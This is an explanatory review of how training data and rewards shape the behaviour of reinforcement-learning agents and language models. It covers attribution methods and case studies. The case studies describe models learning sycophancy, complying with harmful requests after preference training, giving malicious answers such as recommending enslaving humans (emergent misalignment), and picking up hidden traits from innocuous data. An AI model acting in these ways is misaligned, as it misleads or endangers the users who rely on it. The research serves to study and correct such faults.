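The average final p is 51.2% in the normal run. To replay, the engineer combines the final values from the last column with the chances from the normal run. This gives 51.6%, so by this measure the learner would have been slightly better off without the first reward. To recollect, the engineer combines the same values with the chances from the changed run instead. The average falls to 27.5%, so by this measure the first reward helped a great deal.

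The disagreement comes from the division by p. A learner that still pulls A only 25% of the time gets a bigger boost from its next successful pull of A. Replay includes the bigger boost but doesn't account for this pull now happening half as often.

Rege's informal explanation of the result differs from the proof, which relies on a first reward of 1, as above. The explanation describes a learner that pulls the worse arm, receives no reward and corrects itself. But under the stated rule, a reward of zero leaves p unchanged, so the learner would correct nothing.

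The gap between the two answers has a simple form. Let c be a possible continuation (everything that happens after the experience in question), Q(c) its probability and F(c) the final result. Q′(c) and F′(c) are the same quantities after the change. Then

change under recollection = Σ Q(c) [F′(c) − F(c)] + Σ [Q′(c) − Q(c)] F′(c)

The first sum is the average change under replay. The second is a correction for the shift in future data. In the example they are +0.4 and −24.1 percentage points, for a total of −23.7. Rege proves the corresponding formula for a very small change in the weight of an experience:

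recollection influence = average replay influence + Σ Q̇(c) F(c)

where Q̇(c) is the rate at which the probability of c changes with the weight. The correction is zero if the experience has no effect on which continuations occur, or if all continuations lead to the same final result.

### When recorded data are not enough

Rege shows that even complete records of the unchanged training process may not be enough for an engineer to work out the correction. Such records would give the probability of each continuation and the result of replaying each one with any weight on the suspect experience.

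The proof constructs a learner whose state is a single number, θ. After the first round, θ is 0 if the learner updated normally and −1 if it skipped the update. In the second round, the environment returns a 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γθ)), and otherwise a 0. This value becomes the final result. The number γ describes how the environment reacts to the learner, and nobody knows its value.

| | γ = 4 | γ = 0 | γ = −4 |
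| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a 1 in normal training | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Effect of skipping the update, by replay | None | None | None |
| Chance of a 1 after skipping the update | 1.8% | 50% | 98.2% |

The three environments produce identical records and replays. But skipping the update makes a final result of 1 almost impossible in one environment, changes nothing in another, and makes a 1 almost certain in the third. The only way to tell the environments apart is to run the changed learner or to know how the environment works.

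Many environments are less mysterious than this. A Sokoban board responds to the agent's moves and is unaffected by the weights that produced them. When a learner influences its future data only through its actions, Rege proves that normal records can be enough. The probability of a continuation after the change is then its original probability times

Λ = Π π′(aₛ | xₛ) / π(aₛ | xₛ)

where the product runs over all later steps, and π and π′ are the original and changed policies' probabilities of the recorded action aₛ in situation xₛ. In the two-arm example, a pull of A has a ratio of 25%/50% = 0.5, which turns its original 50% into 25%. The engineer has to know the learning rule and the policy, the final measure has to be computable from the records, and every continuation that the changed learner could produce must also have been possible for the original one.

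The result no longer applies if people choose the next training problems after testing the current model and nobody knows how they choose. It also assumes that the engineer knows the probabilities of all the continuations, but a single training run supplies only one continuation. Long runs are also difficult to handle. If each of 1,000 later actions is 1% more likely under the changed policy, the product of the probability ratios is about 21,000, so a few recorded runs can dominate the average.

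An engineer with a simulator and a saved checkpoint can avoid these problems by measuring recollection directly. For the two-arm learner, it would take about 30 reruns with the first update and 30 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. The effect of that update is unusually large, and measuring the effect of most experiences in a long run would take far more reruns.

### Attribution within one round

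In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem by looking at short stretches of training. They study proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that alternates between collecting data and learning from them. In most of their experiments, the agent collects 2,048 records in each round and then makes ten passes over them. Each record contains a situation, an action, a reward and an estimate of the action's advantage. The data are fixed within a round, so the researchers can use an ordinary attribution method.

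They score the records with a version of TracIn that replaces the test loss with f, a measure of the behaviour the engineer wants to explain. If the engineer wants to explain why an agent takes action a in situation s, f is log π(a | s). If the engineer wants to explain how well the agent performs, f is the average of log π(a | s) times the estimated advantage. A positive score means the record helped increase f.

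The most harmful records tended to have wrong advantage estimates. In FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a hole, these records included moves away from the goal that the agent had rated as better than average. Hu and colleagues compared the agent's ratings with averages over many simulated games and found that a large share of the harmful records had ratings with the wrong sign. This explanation is useful because an engineer can check it without knowing anything about gradients.

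They also tracked how an agent in a driving simulator developed the habit of slowing down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were any in which slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly, whatever the traffic. Later, they were mostly records of similar traffic. Near the end of training, the scores were close to zero and mostly noise. Because each round was analyzed separately, the scores can show which records strengthened the habit in a particular round, but not which earlier experiences led the agent to drive so close behind other cars.

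Hu and colleagues then removed harmful records before each round of learning. Across six environments, the agent needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match standard training, though these figures come from the best of several removal rates. Removing random records made training worse. When they trained a 2.7-billion-parameter language model to produce less toxic text, filtering cut total running time to about a quarter. The scores evidently contain useful information about the next update. But the researchers say their method has no clear counterfactual interpretation, mainly because it leaves out each record's effect on future data, and that the resulting errors could grow exponentially over rounds.

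### Following an experience across rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) extend attribution over several rounds in *RL-IF*. Their clearest evidence that this matters comes from LunarLander, a game in which the agent must land a spacecraft on a pad. They removed single records and measured the effect after different numbers of rounds. Two records that helped stabilise the lander looked harmful when measured early but proved beneficial in the long run. Single-round attribution also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

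Their estimator, RL-IF, tracks Δ, the shift in the agent's parameters that results from removing a record z. It begins with the update that the agent would have missed:

Δ = (η/b) ∇ℓ(z)

where ℓ is the loss and b is the batch size. Each later step in the same round multiplies the shift by a matrix A. From the next round on, each step also adds a term for the changed data:

Δ_new = A Δ + B Δ_start

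A = I − (η/b) H and B = −(η/b) Σₓ ∇ℓ(x) ∇log P(x)ᵀ

H is the Hessian of the loss, summed over the batch. Δ_start is the shift at the beginning of the current round, when the agent collected the data, and P(x) is the probability that its policy would collect record x. At the end of training, the score is the product of Δ and the gradient of the behaviour being explained.

The factor A is the same as in unrolled differentiation, and in the earlier one-parameter example it was 0.6. The new factor, B, adjusts the effect of record x on the parameters for how much more or less often the changed policy would collect x, which is estimated by the product of ∇log P(x) and Δ_start. B can only reweight records that the original agent collected, so it can't supply a record that only the changed agent would have found.

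Liu and colleagues tested the estimator on two simulated robots, a four-legged Ant and a HalfCheetah. They removed subsets of the data, retrained the agents over two consecutive rounds, and let the changed agents collect new data in the second round. They measured its accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
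| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF without B | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with B | 0.192 | 0.218 |

RL-IF was more accurate than TracIn, but its LDS of about 0.2 is still low. MAGIC scored above 0.9 in experiments on fixed data. Part of the shortfall may come from noise, because the retrained agents collect their new data partly at random.

### How much does the change in future data matter?

Including B made almost no difference in these tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that the change in parameters usually dominates, and they support this with a proof that B's relative contribution grows slowly over rounds. The proof assumes that the learning rate falls in proportion to the number of rounds since the record in question. They add that the effect on future data may be larger in settings they did not study.

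This result is compatible with Rege's. In a two-round test, a record from the first round can change the collected data only once, so the test gives little indication of what happens when the data and the policy keep changing each other. The practical version of B is also incomplete, because it uses the probability of an action alone instead of the probability of reaching a situation and acting there. A robot that leans slightly to the left will soon be in different postures, which the simplified B ignores. The nearly equal scores in the table therefore show that this version of B adds little, but future data could still matter.

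Rege also proves that replay can be accurate under the right conditions. For a two-armed learner with a constant learning rate η and N rounds left, the gap between average replay influence and recollection influence is at most

N²η² / (16c³)

This holds if the learner's probability of pulling each arm never falls below c, the learning rate η is at most c/(1 − c), and the final measure changes no faster than the policy. The example with opposite answers doesn't meet these conditions, because its second learning rate was 2 and the limit on η is always below 1.

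The guarantee weakens as more rounds remain. With c = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the replay influence can be at most 0.0025. With one round left, the gap is at most about 0.00006, so replay is very accurate unless the influence is tiny. With 100 rounds left, the bound on the gap is 0.625, which is 250 times the largest possible replay influence and so guarantees nothing. The real gap may be much smaller than the bound. But engineers who lower the learning rate usually train for more rounds, which offsets some of the benefit. Successful training also tends to make a policy more confident, which lowers c, and halving c makes the bound eight times as large.

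Rege suggests a compromise between average replay and recollection. The engineer lets the future data respond to the change for L rounds, then uses the data distribution from normal training for the rest. Setting L to 0 gives average replay, and setting it to the number of remaining rounds gives recollection. A method that looks only a few rounds ahead therefore approximates recollection, with an error that comes from the rounds it leaves out.

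Replay is also the right thing to measure when an engineer is choosing among records already collected and wants to know the effect of removing some of them. Liu and colleagues built a filter for this called RINSE, which trains an agent for up to five rounds, scores all the records without using B, removes the most harmful ones and retrains on the rest. Across six environments, it needed 25% to 55% less data than standard PPO to reach the same performance, and it was more data-efficient than Hu and colleagues' filter in all six. Explaining why a finished agent has a bad habit requires measuring recollection over the whole run, which none of these experiments did.

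### A planted habit with a known cause

It can be hard to find the responses that taught a language model a habit, even without the question of future data. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution methods on a habit whose cause was known. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (1.5 billion parameters), learned by GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt. The habit was to write the invented word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained another invented word, "frobnitz". During the first 200 of 1,000 training steps, a random half of the rollouts (recorded responses) earned a large bonus if they contained QZXBT.

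Three runs with different seeds all produced models with the habit, with QZXBT appearing in 100%, 40% and 70% of responses to 20 test prompts. To check that the bonus was a cause, Nautiyal removed the rewarded rollouts and retrained. The share of responses with QZXBT fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in the three runs, while removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. This check used an earlier version of the experiment in which the bonus applied throughout training, so it is only indirect evidence that the bonus was a cause in the main experiment.

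Attribution methods then had to find the rewarded rollouts. Each method ranked all the rollouts and selected as many from the top as had received the bonus. The table gives the share of selected rollouts that had actually received it. "Targeted" methods, such as versions of TracIn and TRAK, compare each rollout's gradient with the gradient for producing QZXBT. The control ranks rollouts by gradient size and uses no information about the habit.

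| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best targeted method | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Gradient size alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance, but the control, gradient size alone, did slightly better than they did on two of the three seeds. GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. The bonus made rewards differ, so steps with a bonus tended to have larger gradients, whatever the bonus was for.

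These methods also used a single gradient for all the responses in a training step, so they could find the steps in which the model learned something but could not pick out individual responses. Among the early steps that produced an update, every method was within about three percentage points of chance.

### Fluency and unstable verdicts

Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each response. The training logs did not include the text, so these were new responses from a checkpoint at step 100. The test measured whether a method ranked responses with QZXBT above responses without it from the same group, with 0.5 being chance and 1 a perfect score.

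By that step, 82% to 93% of responses contained QZXBT, so a response without it was unusual for the model. A simple measure of fluency, the average log-probability the model gave to the words of a response, could therefore identify the habit fairly well. On seed 2, fluency scored 0.72, while the targeted methods scored 0.65 and 0.67. A method that did well in this test might only have been detecting typical responses.

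Nautiyal removed the part of the scores that fluency could explain, then compared the direction of the gradients (how well they matched the gradient for QZXBT) with their size.

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient direction | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Gradient size | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

A researcher who ran only seed 1 could have concluded that direction identifies the habit and size does not, and one who ran only seed 0 could have concluded the opposite. Even without any new training, a new set of responses from the same seed 1 checkpoint lowered the score for direction from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer clearly above chance. The usual error margins don't include this variation because they cover only one set of responses from one run.

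One result held for all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient for the QZXBT token alone, instead of the whole response, with a target built from places where the model itself had written QZXBT. Their cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions, was 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. With a target built by inserting QZXBT at the start of a reply, the similarity was close to zero or negative. A few tokens contribute little to the gradient of a long response, so attribution to individual tokens may work better than attribution to whole responses.

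The experiment used only one model, one training algorithm and one planted word. The model had also been trained on ten supervised examples of the habit before reinforcement learning began, so the bonus strengthened an existing association. The response-level tests used text the model was never trained on, so they could measure whether a method recognises the habit in a response, but not whether it finds the responses that caused the habit.

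In this case, searching the text for QZXBT and checking the reward records would have identified nearly all the rewarded rollouts without attribution. Attribution would be more useful for a habit such as flattery, which has no single word to search for, but Nautiyal has not tested whether the token-level signal persists when a habit is spread across a whole response.

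## Can data shape a system in ways their content does not show?

A text search works for Nautiyal's planted word because the word appears in the responses used to train the model to say it. Much tracing relies on this kind of resemblance between a behaviour and the data behind it. For example, an engineer who wants to know why a model keeps praising cats would look for training text about cats. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, training data caused a behaviour, but this kind of search would have found nothing.

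### A fondness for cats, learned from numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. One language model, the teacher, receives a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) such as "You love cats" and continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers keep only the replies that consist entirely of numbers in the requested format. A second model, the student, starts from the same base model as the teacher and trains on those replies without the instruction. When the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, the answer is often "cat".

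Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a tiny model has two parameters, u and v, which both start at 1. Its preference for cats is u, and its tendency to write large numbers is u + v. Raising u to 1.2 produces a teacher with a stronger preference for cats, but it also raises the number tendency from 2 to 2.2. Training a student from the same starting point (1, 1) to match only the 2.2 raises both parameters equally, to 1.1, so its preference for cats increases even though no training example involved cats.

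The effect depends on the starting model. In a differently built model, the number tendency might be 2 + v − u, which is also 2 at the start. Training that student to reach 2.2 would raise v to 1.1 and lower u to 0.9, which would weaken its preference for cats.

In general, let Δ be a small change that turns the starting model into the teacher, and let J be the table of slopes of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters, for whatever inputs the student trains on. On those inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student by

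student's step ≈ η JᵀJΔ

and the product of this step with the teacher's change is

Δ · (student's step) ≈ η ‖JΔ‖²

which cannot be negative. The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher's change came from a step that reduced some loss, the student's step reduces that loss too, or leaves it roughly where it was.

The theorem covers one small training step when the teacher and student start from the same parameters. In the cat experiment, the teacher received an instruction but kept its original parameters, and the student took many steps on sampled text. The theorem helps explain the transfer but does not predict its strength.

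### How robust is the effect?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect in the open models Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3.1. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by keeping the original weights and learning a small correction to each weight matrix. The rank of the correction limits how many independent directions it can use. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64. Neither transferred when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights, so they concluded that the effect is a by-product of LoRA.

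Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. But the effect also appeared without a low rank. A rank-256 student barely picked up the preference from 10,000 examples, but picked it up strongly when the researchers added a penalty on large corrections. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference when the student had far more data.

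Feng and colleagues' argument is stronger, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports transfer without LoRA. But Feng and colleagues report each setting at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so their percentages are best-case figures.

The effect is easy to miss in testing. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned one student under Qwen's default system prompt, which begins with a sentence that identifies the model as Qwen. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves, the teacher's favourite, in 50% of its answers. With no system prompt, it did so in 13%, not far above the 9% before fine-tuning. In similar tests with cats and eagles, switching off the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

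Cloud and colleagues argued that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model, but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. A related effect, called phantom transfer, occurs more readily between different models. In these experiments, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and a language model given the teacher's preference filters out answers that hint at it. Later researchers found that people and language models can often still spot traces of the preference in the remaining answers, so some of this transfer may be ordinary learning from content the filter missed.

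One group of researchers traced the preference in the numbers to "divergence tokens", the rare positions at which teachers with different preferences would have continued the list differently. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when the student's training skipped those tokens. Nobody could pick out these tokens by reading the lists. An engineer would have to run several differently instructed teachers over the same text and compare their predictions.

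*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) looked at activations instead, with students copying the teacher's activations on only a random selection of dimensions. Transfer weakened gradually as the number of dimensions fell, and largely vanished only when one was left. The preference was therefore spread widely over the activations, and almost any small sample of dimensions contained some of it.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

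Also in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, some of which recommended enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The flaws were visible in the data this time, but a search for text about enslaving humans would not have found these examples.

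Two controls narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. A security scanner would flag both insecure data sets, although only one is dangerous to train on. A plausible explanation is that insecure code is evidence of a malicious assistant when nobody asked for it, but of a helpful one when the user requested it for education.

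Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, it listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so filtering out only the obvious errors may not prevent the effect. Part of that difference may come from the grading, which counted absurd answers as incoherent instead of misaligned.

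Reinforcement learning had the same effect when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and cannot specify a malicious character, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the training drew on something already in the model. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on wrong advice. From 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and from those the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest represented a "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their misalignment.

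A feature chosen by looking at misaligned models may only describe what happened to them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before any misaligned model exists and comparing them with random directions. If both studies are right, the model learned the persona from the pre-training text, and training on insecure code activated it.

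### Looking for the persona in pre-training text

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried to find that text. They first trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice, after which the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. From the features that had changed, they hand-picked 126 that seemed relevant, and 25 of these caused misalignment when amplified. Amplifying the strongest, in Google's Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. Amplifying randomly chosen features from the same pool almost never did.

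They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated these features. The developers of the four models have not published their training data, so the documents came from a similar public collection. Stories about villains and accounts of domination and abuse ranked high, along with sarcastic opinion pieces on all sorts of topics.

To test whether such documents could cause the behaviour, Vetter and colleagues matched each one with a suitable user request and fine-tuned models on the pairs. The documents were written by humans and only tidied up by another model. The fine-tuned model with the highest rate of misaligned answers reached 4.6%, and a third of its answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new request-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents, the rate for Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent. Pairs inspired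 by random documents gave a rate of 4.0%.

The selected content made a difference only after a language model had rewritten it. Vetter and colleagues cannot tell whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written phrasing was responsible. They also describe their attribution as correlational. The experiment shows that these documents activate the persona features and that rewritten versions can strengthen misalignment. It does not show that a model that had never read such text would lack the features. Testing this would require a new pre-training run without the documents.

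### Random rewards that improve mathematics

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards given at random, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were correct. The model still gained 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 test, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards.

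If a coin flip sets each reward, every response is as likely to have a positive advantage as a negative one, so the updates should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues explain the gain by clipping, a detail of GRPO. Once a token's probability has moved too far from its old value, say by more than 20%, the algorithm ignores responses that would push it further and keeps those that would push it back. For a token with a probability of 2%, the limits are 1.6% and 2.4%, so clipping can push it in either direction. For a token at 90%, the upper limit is 108%, which it can never reach, so clipping can only push it up. Random rewards can therefore make a model's common choices even more common. Qwen2.5-Math already often reasoned in the style of computer code, and on this account the training made it do so more often.

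*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) objects that the test questions had leaked into Qwen's pre-training data. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it correctly completed 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. On a test without leaked questions, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on a 2025 mathematics competition. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen's internal layers and argues that training with such rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

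*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that investigators have found the contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500, not in the training problems. This does not answer the objection, because leaked test questions would inflate a test score. A better reply is that random rewards have also helped some models outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and clipping.

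Whichever account is right, the record of the reinforcement learning explains very little, because both the coding habit and the leaked questions come from earlier training. An attribution method could correctly report that a certain response shaped the model because its coin came up heads, but an engineer would not learn from this why the model got better at mathematics.

### A fault that a search did find

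Content searches sometimes work. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute. One stage of its training used direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each DPO example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. After this stage, the model sometimes complied with harmful requests if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Before this stage, it had refused the same requests.

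Xiao and Aranguri represented the change in behaviour as a direction, calculated by subtracting the average activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers. They calculated a direction for each training pair in the same way, subtracting the activations for the rejected response from those for the chosen one, and ranked the pairs by how closely their directions matched that of the behaviour change. They then removed the top-ranked pairs, or swapped their chosen and rejected responses, and repeated the DPO stage. The model trained on the original 378,341 pairs complied with 7.63% of the harmful requests.

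| How they ranked the pairs | 3,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 6.78% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| By gradient (LESS) | 3.75% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| By activation direction | 5.13% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| By a language model's toxicity rating | 3.48% | 3.61% | 3.73% |

The toxicity rating, which searches only by content, did best with 3,000 removals. It worked because the pairs that caused the fault resembled it. In many top-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Swapping random pairs also lowered the rate noticeably, so good targeting does not explain all of the drop from swapping.

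### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Blank, Ying and colleagues tried the same method on a different fault in OLMo 3, the next version of the model. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer with remarks such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time afterwards.

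The DPO data contained no examples of the model abandoning a correct answer under pressure. Only 4% of the data consisted of conversations with more than one turn, and a user corrected a fact in only 11 cases. The data also did not appear to reward agreement more generally. A language model that judged every pair found agreement with the user's views in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When just one of the two responses endorsed a false claim by the user, it was usually the rejected one.

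Ranking the pairs by activation direction and removing the top 60,000 of about 260,000 did not reduce sycophancy either. Blank and colleagues also searched the main part of the data for the 25,000 pairs that a sycophantic instruction would make most likely, and trained a model on those alone. That model was at most 3 percentage points more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs.

What mattered was which models had written the responses. In about half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen response and a small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected response. In the same test, the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Blank and colleagues trained 15 further models with other pairs of writers, and the quantity

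ln(sycophancy rate of the chosen writer / sycophancy rate of the rejected writer)

explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy.

One test kept all the text and swapped only the labels. Training on this half of the data produced a sycophancy rate of 35% when the large model's responses were labeled as chosen, and 0.6% when the small model's were. The two data sets contain exactly the same responses, so searching the responses one at a time could not distinguish them.

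The signal is also highly redundant. About 75,000 random pairs from this half were enough to reach the full effect, so deleting any one pair, or even most of them, changes little. The ten web pages that state the same fact pose the same problem on a much smaller scale. The failed removal of 60,000 pairs is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the ranking, because the remaining pairs would probably have been enough however well the method chose which ones to remove.

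Blank and colleagues tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy. But their data came from the published recipe for a real model, while the cat experiment was designed to show a hidden effect.

### Changing the writer or the starting model

Who wrote the data can matter more than its content, so an engineer can remove or replace everything from one writer. Xiao and Aranguri counted how many suspicious responses came from each of the 20 models behind OLMo 2's preference data. Removing all the pairs from the top four models reduced harmful compliance from 7.63% to 2.33%, or to 1.17% when they chose the four with a variant of their ranking. No removal or swap of individual pairs reduced it as far.

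Blank and colleagues instead changed who wrote the responses used to train another open model, Tülu 3. The model had become slightly less sycophantic during its original DPO stage, which used responses from a large pool of writers. The researchers kept the prompts but had Qwen3-32B write the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, and sycophancy more than doubled. Because the prompts and the starting model stayed the same, the new responses must have caused the increase.

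An engineer can also keep the data the same and change the starting model. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training two starting models on identical responses with identical random rewards. One changed more than the other, which only the difference between the starting models can explain. In another test, the rewards were random and the prompts contained strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, so the input still carried information that the rewards did not.

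Swapping the starting model can show that a cause lies in earlier training, but not which documents were responsible. To test a writer's influence, developers can remove that writer's data and retrain, but they need a record of who wrote what. This record is easy to keep when they generate the data themselves. Testing 20 writers this way would take 20 retraining runs.

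## When has an odd behaviour been traced to its cause, and what did it take?

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in the model's answers asked for those words to be included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the investigation led, several months later, to a reward used in training.

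### From a word count to a reward

Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming. But GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more, so the company looked at where the mentions occurred. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and the "Nerdy" one came with an instruction to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

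The instruction to use playful language explained some of this. But the mentions had also increased from one model to the next, and OpenAI suspected that something in the personality training was amplifying them. Using its coding agent, Codex, the company compared responses from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Reinforcement learning makes better-rewarded responses more likely, so this would have made the words more common.

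OpenAI applied that reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instruction, yet a third of the mentions came from conversations without it. So OpenAI tracked how often the mentions appeared during training, with and without the instruction, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate had tripled from 1% to 3% of responses with the instruction, it might have risen from 0.02% to nearly 0.06% without it. The same weights produce both kinds of response, so an update meant for one can easily change the other.

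Developers also fine-tune models on responses that earlier models wrote. If reinforcement learning has made a word more common, that word then appears in the fine-tuning data, and the next model learns it as an ordinary example of good writing. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

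OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward from training and filtered out training data with creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so it still mentioned the creatures, and more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never launched with a Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction telling the model not to mention them.

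### How strong is the evidence?

The goblins were an unusually easy case because a word is easy to count, most of the mentions came from one setting, and OpenAI had kept enough of its training records to compare responses to the same task.

That comparison is the best evidence in the account, but OpenAI doesn't say how much higher the reward scored outputs with the creatures, or how many datasets it used. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with the creatures scoring higher in 16 of them. If the creatures were equally likely to score higher or lower in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, a result at least that high would occur about 1.3% of the time. An audit of 20 such rewards would have a 23% chance of finding at least one result like this. A fluke is still unlikely here, because the reward that stood out was the one for the personality that produced most of the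 goblins.

The evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy to other conversations is weaker. Two trends can rise together because of a third cause, such as another reward or a batch of reused text. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but that shows only how many of them depended on the instruction.

A direct test would repeat the training with only the Nerdy reward removed, using several random seeds, and count mentions of goblins in ordinary conversations. OpenAI does not report such a test. Its fix changed both the reward and the data, so even if a later model never mentioned goblins, that would not show which change had worked.

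The Greek fine-tuning project in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* is designed to isolate the effect of the reward. It specifies four versions of reinforcement learning that use the same data, number of steps, seed and hardware, and differ only in their rewards. One version receives random rewards. If that version does as well as a properly rewarded one on some measure, the researchers withdraw their result for that measure, because the training may only have brought out something the model could already do.

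The Nerdy reward very probably made goblins more common under the Nerdy instruction. How much of the habit elsewhere came from that reward is still unknown.

### Several changes at once

OpenAI had faced a harder case a year earlier. In late April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete. It first attributed the behaviour to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

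OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes a more complicated case, in which a model became sycophantic after an update that combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

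Harmless changes could combine in this way. For example, suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.4 points higher than a flattering one. Two new rewards each score the flattering answer 0.5 points higher, and each gets a quarter of the total weight.

| Rewards in use | Advantage of the candid answer |
| --- | --- |
| Main reward only | 0.4 |
| Main and one new reward | 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.175 |
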